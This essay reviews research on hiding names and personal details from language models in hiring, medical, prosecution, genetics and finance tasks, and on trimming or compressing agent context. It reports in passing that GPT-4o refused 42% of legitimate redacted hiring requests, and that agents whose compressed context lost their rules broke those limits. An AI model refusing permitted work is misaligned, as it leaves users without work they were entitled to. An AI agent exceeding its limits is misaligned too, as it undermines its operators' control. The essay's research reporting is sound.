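Something similar may have happened in France, where the public employment service offered firms anonymous résumés. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) compared volunteer firms that were randomly assigned to receive either anonymous or named résumés. Firms with anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. Behaghel and colleagues give two possible explanations. Recruiters may discount negative signals when they know that a candidate belongs to a minority, as the informed judge does with the career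 gap. Firms that already treated minorities well may also have been more likely to volunteer, in which case there was little discrimination for anonymity to remove.

### Taking the names out

An employer can automatically remove names from résumés before a language model reads them. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues tested this in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), using 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names. Female names raised the overall score by 0.162 points on average. Telling the models to disregard name and gender did not significantly reduce this gap. In an analysis that left out GPT-4o, the gap was 0.139 points, and replacing the name with a placeholder removed 0.135 of them.

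Removing the names was guaranteed to close the gender gap, however, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions, and without it the two prompts were identical. Because of noise, the models still gave different scores in 17% of these identical pairs, even at temperature zero. The experiment shows that the filter found every name, and that removing names had almost no other effect on scores. It can't show whether résumés written by real men and women would have revealed their gender in other ways.

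GPT-4o refused 42% of the redacted requests. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute this to its safety filter reacting to the placeholder, which marked the missing name as a private person's. A plainer label, such as "Candidate 12", might avoid the problem, but they didn't test one. GPT-4o had also shown the strongest preference for female names, so redaction failed most often on the model that most needed it. An employer using GPT-4o with this placeholder would have no score for about two in five applicants.

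### What a résumé reveals without a name

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, studied the proxies that the Japanese study left out. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. Most versions included a short section on community work, activities and interests that pointed to one of five backgrounds: Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. The cues ranged from explicit to faint. Every version listed English as the only language, because tools that redact by field can delete a list of languages as easily as a name.

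Open-weight models identified the intended background in 75.7% of cases. They were always right when the cues were explicit. With faint cues, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five groups. The average depends heavily on the researchers' mix of cues, so it doesn't measure how often models could infer an applicant's background from a real redacted résumé.

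Although the models could recognise a candidate's background, their scores did not differ noticeably because of it. When they rated each résumé's suitability for a job out of 100, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points. The yes-or-no shortlisting decisions were less informative, because most models shortlisted everyone.

Another test on these résumés seemed to show severe discrimination, but only when models had to choose between two versions. They selected minority versions at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo versions, as would happen if the Anglo version won 72 of 100 comparisons and the minority version won 28. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the gap vanished.

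Chen and Xiao conclude that the forced choice created the gap. The models tended to pick whichever résumé came first, and they preferred résumés with the extra section to those without it, even when the section suggested no particular group. But position bias alone can't produce a ratio of 0.39 if each pair appears in both orders. A weak preference between groups may remain, and it would matter to an employer who has one vacancy and must choose between equally rated candidates.

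Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, did find gaps between groups when models scored each résumé separately and could give tied scores. They gave 18 models 4,100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, in which languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies hinted at ethnicity and gender. All applicants for a given job had the same qualifications, so every group should have tied for the top score. On average, a group reached the top score for only about 30% of jobs, and the best and worst groups differed by about six percentage points. Résumés suggesting Chinese or white applicants tended to do best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian applicants worst.

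The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Counting top scores can turn tiny differences into large ones, because a résumé that scores 84 loses the top place to a version that scores 85. That matters if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Tan and colleagues also included languages, and some of their cues, such as a robotics club for men, could suggest useful skills.

They partly answer this last objection. In tests of four models, they changed only the stated language, for jobs that didn't ask for one, and the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often. But about three quarters of Singapore's population is Chinese, so a model might reasonably favor Mandarin as a useful skill at work. A language can be both a proxy for ethnicity and a qualification, and deleting it would deny some applicants credit for a real skill.

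Deleting languages might not be enough to hide a person's ethnicity. Tan and colleagues found that a model's ability to infer ethnicity collapsed when they removed languages, but they had already removed the other cues. Chen and Xiao's experiment shows that those cues can be enough when they are clear.

### Redacting too late

A name can influence how a language model words a résumé, so deleting the name afterward may not hide the person's gender. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, each combined with 40 names. They then deleted the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms. A simple classifier using only the résumés' words still correctly identified whether the name had been male or female for 87.7% of résumés by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 82.5% by GPT-4o-mini and 67.0%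 by Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% for guessing.

The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often wrote a form of *Fachmann*, and Gemini preferred *Profi*. The researchers had merged *Fachmann* and its female counterpart *Fachfrau* into one term but left *Fachkraft* separate, so a more thorough clean-up could have removed this clue. Withholding the name from the model that writes the résumé is easier than anticipating every such pair of synonyms.

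Whether an applicant had a German or Turkish name was almost impossible to recover, with accuracy between 50% and 52% for the same three models. However, the résumés for both groups were based on the same profiles, whereas real applicants may mention different languages, schools or clubs. Leininger and colleagues also tested only whether gender could be recovered, not whether it affected hiring.

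### Removing the wrong details

Redaction can make matters worse if it removes useful facts but leaves the protected attribute in place. *mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya et al., 2025) gave four small models real hospital cases and asked whether a patient needed emergency care or should receive opioids. Each case appeared with 12 combinations of race and gender, and once with neither. The researchers then cut the clinical details in two steps, until only the patient's age and main complaint remained alongside race and gender.

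Their fairness score combines five measures of how much the models' probabilities vary across these versions, and a score of 1 means they found no significant unfairness. The score fell for every model on both tasks when the models were given the least clinical detail. For Mistral-7B's opioid decisions, it fell from 0.71 with the full notes to 0.55 with a summary and 0.17 with the least detail. When a model has few medical facts to use, a word like "Black" or "female" can have more influence on its decision.

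The intermediate cut had a less consistent effect and raised the score in two of the eight combinations of model and task. Several of the models were barely better than chance even with the full notes, and often gave everyone the same answer, which can look fair. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a competent model would respond to missing detail. It is still a reason to be wary of crude redaction, because a filter that deletes the medical history but misses the word "Hispanic" would create the same situation.

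### Hiding race inside the model

If a college or hobby reveals an applicant's race, hiding race means removing that detail too, even though the employer may want to know it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) left the résumé intact and edited the model's internal activations instead.

One study began with hiring prompts in which instructions against discrimination appeared to work. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture brought bias back. Mistral Small's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black candidates. Every gap that emerged in any model favored Black or female candidates. Removing the company's remarks about diversity made little difference. Asking for reasoning before the decision eliminated the racial gap in three commercial models, but the gap returned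 when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The edit relies on the finding that models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their activations. For race, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts about Black and white people, and average its activations for each group at every layer.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, after adjusting for how much each activation normally varies. This gives a direction u, scaled to length one.
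3. Find b, the point halfway between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads a real application, move each activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose activations for white people average 6 and those for Black people average 2, so b is 4. Activations at 5.5 and 2.5 would both move to 4. Their components at right angles to the direction would not change.

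In four open-weight models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below one. It also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned an alumni group, either from a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse or from Georgetown or Emory. The models had favored the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that preference even though the résumés still mentioned the college. The researchers had derived the direction from separate prompts about race, which suggests that race caused much of the gap, although the colleges also differ in prestige.

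The method lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model can't use it. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for Black and white people and for men and women. It also doesn't help with the career gap, because a model that can't represent motherhood will misjudge the gap just as a blinded reader would. A model that blinds itself by sending a redacted question to a fresh copy will make the same mistake.

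### When people choose blind

Hiding personal details can help or hurt a group's chances, depending on which way the decision-makers were already leaning. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked over 2,100 Australian public servants to shortlist five of 16 invented candidates for an executive post. Compared with the same CV with a number instead of a name, a woman's name made selection 2.9% more likely and a man's name made it 3.2% less likely. The largest effect was for an Indigenous woman, who was 22.2% more likely to be shortlisted when her CV identified her. None of the other results for individual minority candidates was statistically significant.

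Hiscox and colleagues warn that hiding names could set back efforts to increase diversity. Their data support that prediction, at least for an exercise in which reviewers knew they were in a study. But the data don't show that blinding is less fair. By the standard of unawareness, the shortlists made with names visible were unfair, because identical CVs did better under women's names. Someone who wants employers to make up for disadvantages earlier in women's careers would see the same preference as a remedy. Employers who use language models also have to choose between these views, since recent hiring audits have mostly found gaps that favor women and minorities.

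The best-known evidence for blinding comes from American orchestras that put a screen between musicians and the hiring committee. When Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating impartiality*, compared all the musicians, women did slightly worse relative to men with a screen than without one. They suspected that blind auditions had attracted less qualified women, though they couldn't show this. They therefore focused on musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. Among these musicians, the screen improved a woman's chance of advancing from a preliminary round, relative to a man's, by about 11 percentage points, and her relative chance of success in finals by about 33 points.

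Those estimates are very uncertain. The standard errors imply a plausible range from −2 to 24 points for preliminary rounds and from −2 to 69 for finals. In the raw data for finals, these women won 4 times in 17 attempts behind a screen and 2 times in 23 without one. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in Reason's *Junk science*, objected to "making a big deal about point estimates when the standard errors are so large". The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) counters that noisy data don't prove that the screen had no effect or that nobody discriminated.

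In semifinals, the screen seemed to hurt women. Goldin and Rouse suggest that committees may have deliberately advanced women at this stage when they could see who was playing. If so, the screen removed a preference for women, as numbered CVs did in Australia.

Auditions are also unusually well suited to hiding personal details, because the committee hears the skill it is hiring for and needs fewer background facts to interpret it. A résumé is only indirect evidence of how someone will work, and its details are easier to misread.

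### Two looks at the same case

A decision-maker can also judge a case blind first and then look at the full file. Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to use a redacted file when first deciding whether to bring charges, and then review the complete one, with exceptions for some crimes. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024), they must also collect anonymous data and make it available for research.

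The second look gives prosecutors a chance to correct a mistake like the one about the career gap. It also produces two decisions for each case, which are close to a counterfactual pair. If prosecutors added charges at the second look more often for Black suspects than for white ones, that would be a reason to investigate. The comparison is imperfect because the complete file reveals other details besides race, and a prosecutor who has recorded one decision may be reluctant to change it.

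Redacting every file takes money and staff. Law360 reported in July 2025 that San Francisco's district attorney couldn't begin without an estimated $1.4 million for software and about seven employees. The San Bernardino County District Attorney has been developing a system that uses OpenAI's technology, beginning with cases from one police agency. A language model has to read the suspect's race to redact it, but it can redact the files without deciding whether to bring charges.

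*Justice without Sight*, a law-review commentary on the Californian law, argues that redaction can't undo racial patterns that arise before the file reaches the prosecutor. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, a blinded prosecutor will charge more of them. Some will return later with a longer criminal record, which the prosecutor can read even with every mention of race removed.

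## Does hiding or trimming context make judgments more accurate?

Removing distracting text from the context window can make a model more accurate, but every method of removal sometimes deletes something the model needed. In finance, researchers disagree about whether hiding company names does more good than harm.

### A fresh context for each item

The simplest method is to judge each item in a fresh context. To grade essays, a program sends the instructions with one essay, records the grade, and starts again with the same instructions and the next essay. This prevents earlier verdicts from shifting later ones, as they did in Temkit's experiment, and prevents items in the same prompt from affecting each other. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that roughly 5% to 15% of a model's decisions differed between grading in batches and grading one item at a time, though that difference doesn't show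 which decisions were better.

There is some evidence that models review their own work better in a fresh context. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a review in a new session was better than a repeated review in the session that had produced the work, where the model's earlier reasoning was still in the context window. The two reviews also differed in language, so the new session may not explain the whole difference.

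Starting with a fresh context can remove information the model needs to understand a question. If a user describes a bad knee over ten messages and then asks which shoes to buy, the last message alone is a question about shoes in general. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) replayed final messages without the earlier conversation, and the answer changed materially in a weighted 44.7% of cases. A judge that sees one item at a time also can't compare it with other items.

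### Rewriting the prompt before answering

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had the model clean up the prompt itself. Their method takes two calls:

1. The model rewrites the prompt, keeping what bears on the question and leaving out the rest, such as the user's opinion.
2. A new call answers from the rewritten prompt alone.

One of the arithmetic problems asks how many pieces of candy Mary has, and mentions that Max has 1,000 more books than she does. LLaMA-2-70B-chat included the books in its equations and answered 328. The rewrite left out Max, and the same model then correctly answered 25.

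The researchers also added a user's tentative opinion to 200 trivia questions. Rewriting raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model scored with no opinion in the prompt. On arithmetic problems with an on-topic distractor, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3%.

When an opinion was correct, however, the model did better with it than without it, and the rewrite removed this benefit. A rewrite can also make the question ambiguous. In one example, "Which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar?" became "Who performs with the band Dogstar?", which has several right answers. The full question still appeared elsewhere in the rewrite, and the model answered correctly.

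Keeping the original prompt alongside the rewrite prevents such losses but leaves the distractor in the window. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes a later alternative in which the model writes down which parts of the text it will attend to, and the software masks the rest. Unlike the mask on intrusion heads, this mask follows a choice that an operator can read. In both this method and rewriting, though, the model chooses what to keep after reading the distractor.

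### Compressing an agent's history

An agent's history grows with every action, so developers often shorten it. Dixit, Bastos and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, try to keep only the steps that will affect what the agent does next:

1. When the history exceeds a set length, the software divides it into steps, each containing the agent's reasoning, its action and the result.
2. A second model call drafts several plans for the rest of the task and lists the past steps that each plan depends on.
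3. The software keeps every step that a large enough share of the plans cite.
4. Another call looks through the remaining steps for anything the agent would suffer from forgetting, such as a password that failed, and rescues it.
5. The software keeps these steps word for word and deletes the others.

The rescue exists because a plan describes what to do, and so rarely cites a dead end. Without a record of the failed password, the agent may try it again. The researchers tested the method on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, and OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the results were:

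| History the agent received | AppWorld tasks completed (%) | OfficeBench tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 56.0 | 76.8 |
| Only the most recent part | 45.8 | 67.4 |
| Parts found by a search | 27.4 | 65.3 |
| A version that a model compressed on a general instruction | 43.5 | 71.6 |
| FOCUS without the rescue | 56.5 | 78.9 |
| FOCUS with the rescue | 64.9 | 77.9 |

The percentages fit totals of 168 tasks on AppWorld and 95 on OfficeBench, so the best gain on AppWorld is 15 tasks and the gains on OfficeBench are only one or two. The AppWorld gain could be partly luck, but success there also rose, to between 58.3% and 65.5%, when four other models did the compression. The losses from trimming by age or by search are larger, so these simpler methods were clearly a bad choice for this agent. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini, however, did slightly better with only its recent history (39.3%)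 than with all of it (35.7%).

Many products replace old history with a summary, which can introduce errors as well as omit facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in its summary, and it had no way to tell recorded facts from the summarizer's guesses. Agents probably follow their summaries in successful runs too, so this figure doesn't show how often summaries mislead them.

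*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that recent events influence an agent less once they have been summarized. Omitting a rule can be more serious. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), compression that kept the limits on what the agent was allowed to do was harmless, but dropping them led to many violations.

Old tool results may be safer to delete. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) replaced used tool results with short markers in 18 long sessions, which removed about half the context. LLM judges rated the next reply higher with the trimmed history than with the full one. The test covered only one reply per session, so it couldn't show whether the agent would have needed a deleted result later.

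### Replacing names with codes

Even a single name in the context window can lead a model to draw on what it learned about that name in training. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) hides names that might do this when the model's task is to analyze a table of data. A program replaces each name with the same code, such as Gene_088, wherever it appears. The analyst looks for other columns that reveal the identity and drops or blurs them. The program then shuffles the rows and sends the coded and named tables to the model in separate fresh contexts. It turns the codes back into names and compares the two answers.

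Cuccarese gave Claude 100 candidate genes for each of four cancers, with seven measurements per gene, and asked for the 20 best drug targets based only on those numbers. In colorectal cancer, the well-known gene KRAS ranked first when Claude saw its name and fifth when a code replaced it. Hiding the names changed an average of 16% of the top 20, or about three genes. Claude recovered all 11 known drug targets both with and without the names. Since neither version could have scored higher, the tie is weak evidence that hiding names doesn't reduce accuracy.

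In a second test, the model chose 20 undervalued companies from about 500. Hiding the stock-market symbols changed between six and eight of the 20 choices in each of five repeats, and seven on average.

Cuccarese doesn't report whether two runs with the names visible would have differed as much, and the cancer results come from single runs. The five repeats show that the gap between named and coded lists is stable, but not how much of it is noise. If two named lists shared only 15 companies, for example, chance would account for about five of the seven changes. Cuccarese points out that two companies moved up in four of the five repeats when their symbols were visible. But if symbols had no effect and every company moved up or down at random, about 19% of companies would move up in at least four of the five repeats.

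The model's explanations are better evidence that names matter. With the name visible, Claude justified its choice of KRAS by citing drugs that act on it, which the table didn't mention. The code may not have hidden the gene completely, though. In one explanation from the coded version, Claude referred to mutations in the "GTPase domain", which none of the seven measurements could have revealed. Cuccarese also warns that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS.

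Cuccarese doesn't claim that the coded lists are more accurate. Drugs that act on KRAS already exist, which is a good reason to consider it a drug target, so a company looking for the best target may want the model to use that fact. Replacing names with codes is useful for finding out what the supplied data support by themselves, but it can also remove information in a name, such as the ending "-mab", which marks a drug as a monoclonal antibody.

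### Names and missing evidence

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested when names cause models to recall memorized information. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave those people the names of 995 celebrities or invented names, and asked three models to record each person's occupation, age and country. The models had to use only the text and could answer "cannot determine".

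When the text contradicted what a model had learned about a celebrity in training, no model answered from memory. When the text didn't mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for invented names. For example, it recorded Sheryl Crow as an entertainer when the text said only that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did this.

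About 98.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported answers were true of the celebrity. Hiding the name therefore makes the record more faithful to the text but can remove true information. Whether this makes the record more accurate depends on its purpose. If the person in the text only shares the celebrity's name, the facts the model remembers are likely to be both unsupported by the text and false of that person.

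Replacing the name with a placeholder removed the effect entirely, as did adding one sentence warning that the person might merely share a celebrity's name. Christian and Mazor's instructions to ignore race and gender worked much less well. The warning may have worked better because there was an easy correct answer, "cannot determine", so the model didn't have to work out what it would otherwise have decided. But on texts that stated the person's gender, the warning lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, while hiding the name raised it to 100%.

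These results suggest that names have the most influence when the evidence is weak. Consistent with this, Cuccarese's lists changed most for the brain cancer in which the measurements separated the genes least. But noise would produce the same pattern, because rankings are least stable when the genes are close together.

### The dispute over company names

Investors use language models to judge whether news is good or bad for a company, and test the method on old news. The model's training data may include what happened next, which gives the model an unfair advantage called look-ahead bias. General information about the company from training may also distort the model's judgment of the news.

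Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. They then repeated the test with the company's name and best-known products replaced by "Blahblahblah". A simulated portfolio bought shares after good news, bet against them after bad news, and held each position for about a day. The table gives its average daily return in hundredths of a percent, before trading costs:

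| Headlines | Names visible | Names hidden | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, during the training period | 25.1 | 31.0 | 7% |
| Thomson Reuters, during the training period | 10.7 | 13.8 | 2% |
| Collected from the web, after the training period | 16.3 | 11.1 | 23% |
| Thomson Reuters, after the training period | 6.1 | 12.2 | 6% |

During the training period, the version with names earned less, even though look-ahead bias should have helped it. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the model's general knowledge of companies hurt more than its knowledge of later events helped. After the training period, the advantage of hiding names is uncertain.

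Higher returns don't necessarily mean more accurate judgments. For Thomson Reuters headlines from the training period, showing the name mainly made GPT-3.5 take a side more often. The paper's counts imply that it took a side on 33% of headlines with the name shown and was right on 51% of those. With the name hidden, it took a side on 26% and was right on 50% of those.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anonymization and Information Loss* that hiding names destroys useful information. In their example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs can be a sign of trouble at a struggling retailer but of discipline at a profitable technology company, and the two announcements look the same once the name and the number are removed.

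Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini 2,488 transcripts of companies' calls with investors, all from after its training data ended to exclude look-ahead bias. The model estimated the chance that a credit-rating agency would downgrade the company within a year. The researchers compared the original transcripts with two masked versions. A program replaced names, places, numbers and dates in one version, and a language model masked and rephrased the text in the other to prevent recognition.

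When the model read the original text, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a real downgrade. The increase was 4.7 points when it read the program's version and 4.9 points when it read the rephrased one. The masked scores added no detectable information beyond the original score.

The program replaced about 19% of the text, much more than "Blahblahblah" did, but names mattered too. Leaving only the names of people and organizations visible raised the program's figure from 4.7 to 5.8 points, as did leaving only numbers and dates visible. GPT-4o-mini could still name 67% of the companies the program tried to hide. Rephrasing cut this to 9%.

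Part of the loss came from passages that remained after the masking. The model often cited the same passage in both versions but interpreted it differently, usually seeing it as a sign of greater risk when it didn't know which company it was.

The two papers overlap most on headlines. Wu and colleagues analyzed 52,716 headlines, again from after the training period. The version with names predicted returns slightly better, but once the researchers accounted for factors such as company size, both versions explained about the same share of the variation.

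Hiding names therefore looks most useful for old headlines about large companies, where the model may remember later events and the text contains little to correct its impression of the company. Keeping names looks better for new and long documents, where knowing the company helps the model interpret figures and plans. This division is tentative because the two papers also differ in model, mask and outcome, and no experiment varies these one at a time. If masking makes predictions from old texts worse, it may have removed either the unfair advantage of remembering later events or useful information about the company. Repeating the comparison on texts published after the model was trained can help show which.

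### How much of a prompt can go?

Users can often remove or generalize most of the personal details in a prompt without getting a worse answer. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, marked the personal details in users' prompts and tried to delete each one or make it vaguer, for example by changing "New York" to "a city in the U.S." They started from the most heavily edited version and restored details step by step until the answer was as good as the original prompt's.

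On open-ended requests, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details in the prompts and needed only vague versions of another 8.6%. For the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 19.3% and 11.0%. The software restored the original details in the answers before a judge compared them, so a letter addressed to a placeholder could pass.

GPT-4.1 did not need 98.0% of the details in multiple-choice questions on medicine and law. The researchers kept only questions that all nine of their models answered correctly five times in a row, so this result applies to easy questions.

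Zhou and colleagues don't establish why stronger models need fewer details. These models may be better at working around placeholders or at inferring what is missing, and some of the public test questions may have been in their training data.

Models were poor at predicting which details they could do without. When they had to decide in one step, without trying out the edited prompt, they usually made a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it, which reveals more private information than necessary. They also sometimes chose to delete details that the answer needed, which is the worse mistake for accuracy.

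### When to withhold, when to keep, and how to check

Withholding an item makes sense if changing it could not change the right answer and removing it leaves the rest of the text intelligible. Earlier verdicts on unrelated items and search results about another subject usually meet both conditions. Withholding names makes sense when the task is to report what a text or table supports by itself, or when the test uses events the model may remember.

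Trimming should leave in anything the model needs to interpret what remains, including figures, dates, definitions and the earlier messages that a question refers to. An agent's context should also keep its restrictions and failed attempts. Names should stay when outside knowledge belongs in the answer. Anything the model might need later should be stored where the model can retrieve it.

For a filter that sometimes makes mistakes, the decision depends on how often it does. Let g be the accuracy gained by removing distractors, e the share of cases in which the filter deletes something necessary, and l the accuracy lost in those cases. The filter helps on average if

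g > e × l.

If distractors lower accuracy by 5 percentage points and a missing fact lowers it by 60, a filter improves accuracy only if it deletes necessary facts in fewer than 5/60, or 8.3%, of cases.

An operator can check this with a paired run:

1. Collect cases with known right answers, including some in which the item ought to matter.
2. Run each case with and without the item, in fresh contexts, and repeat both versions to measure the noise floor.
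3. Score both versions against the right answers, and read the cases that only the full version got right to find out what the filter removed.

For an agent, both runs should start from the same point in the task. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) does this by keeping the environment and the agent fixed and replacing only the context.

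Running each case with and without masking can show which cases need a person's attention, even when nobody knows the right answers. In Wang and Song's experiment, the masked and unmasked judgments differed on 1.6% to 12.5% of items, depending on the model.

The number of cases matters because only cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show which version is more accurate. Suppose each version is run once on 100 cases, and only the filtered version is right on 12 of them and only the full version on 4. If filtering made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. With 200 cases and a split of 24 to 8, the probability would be below 1%.
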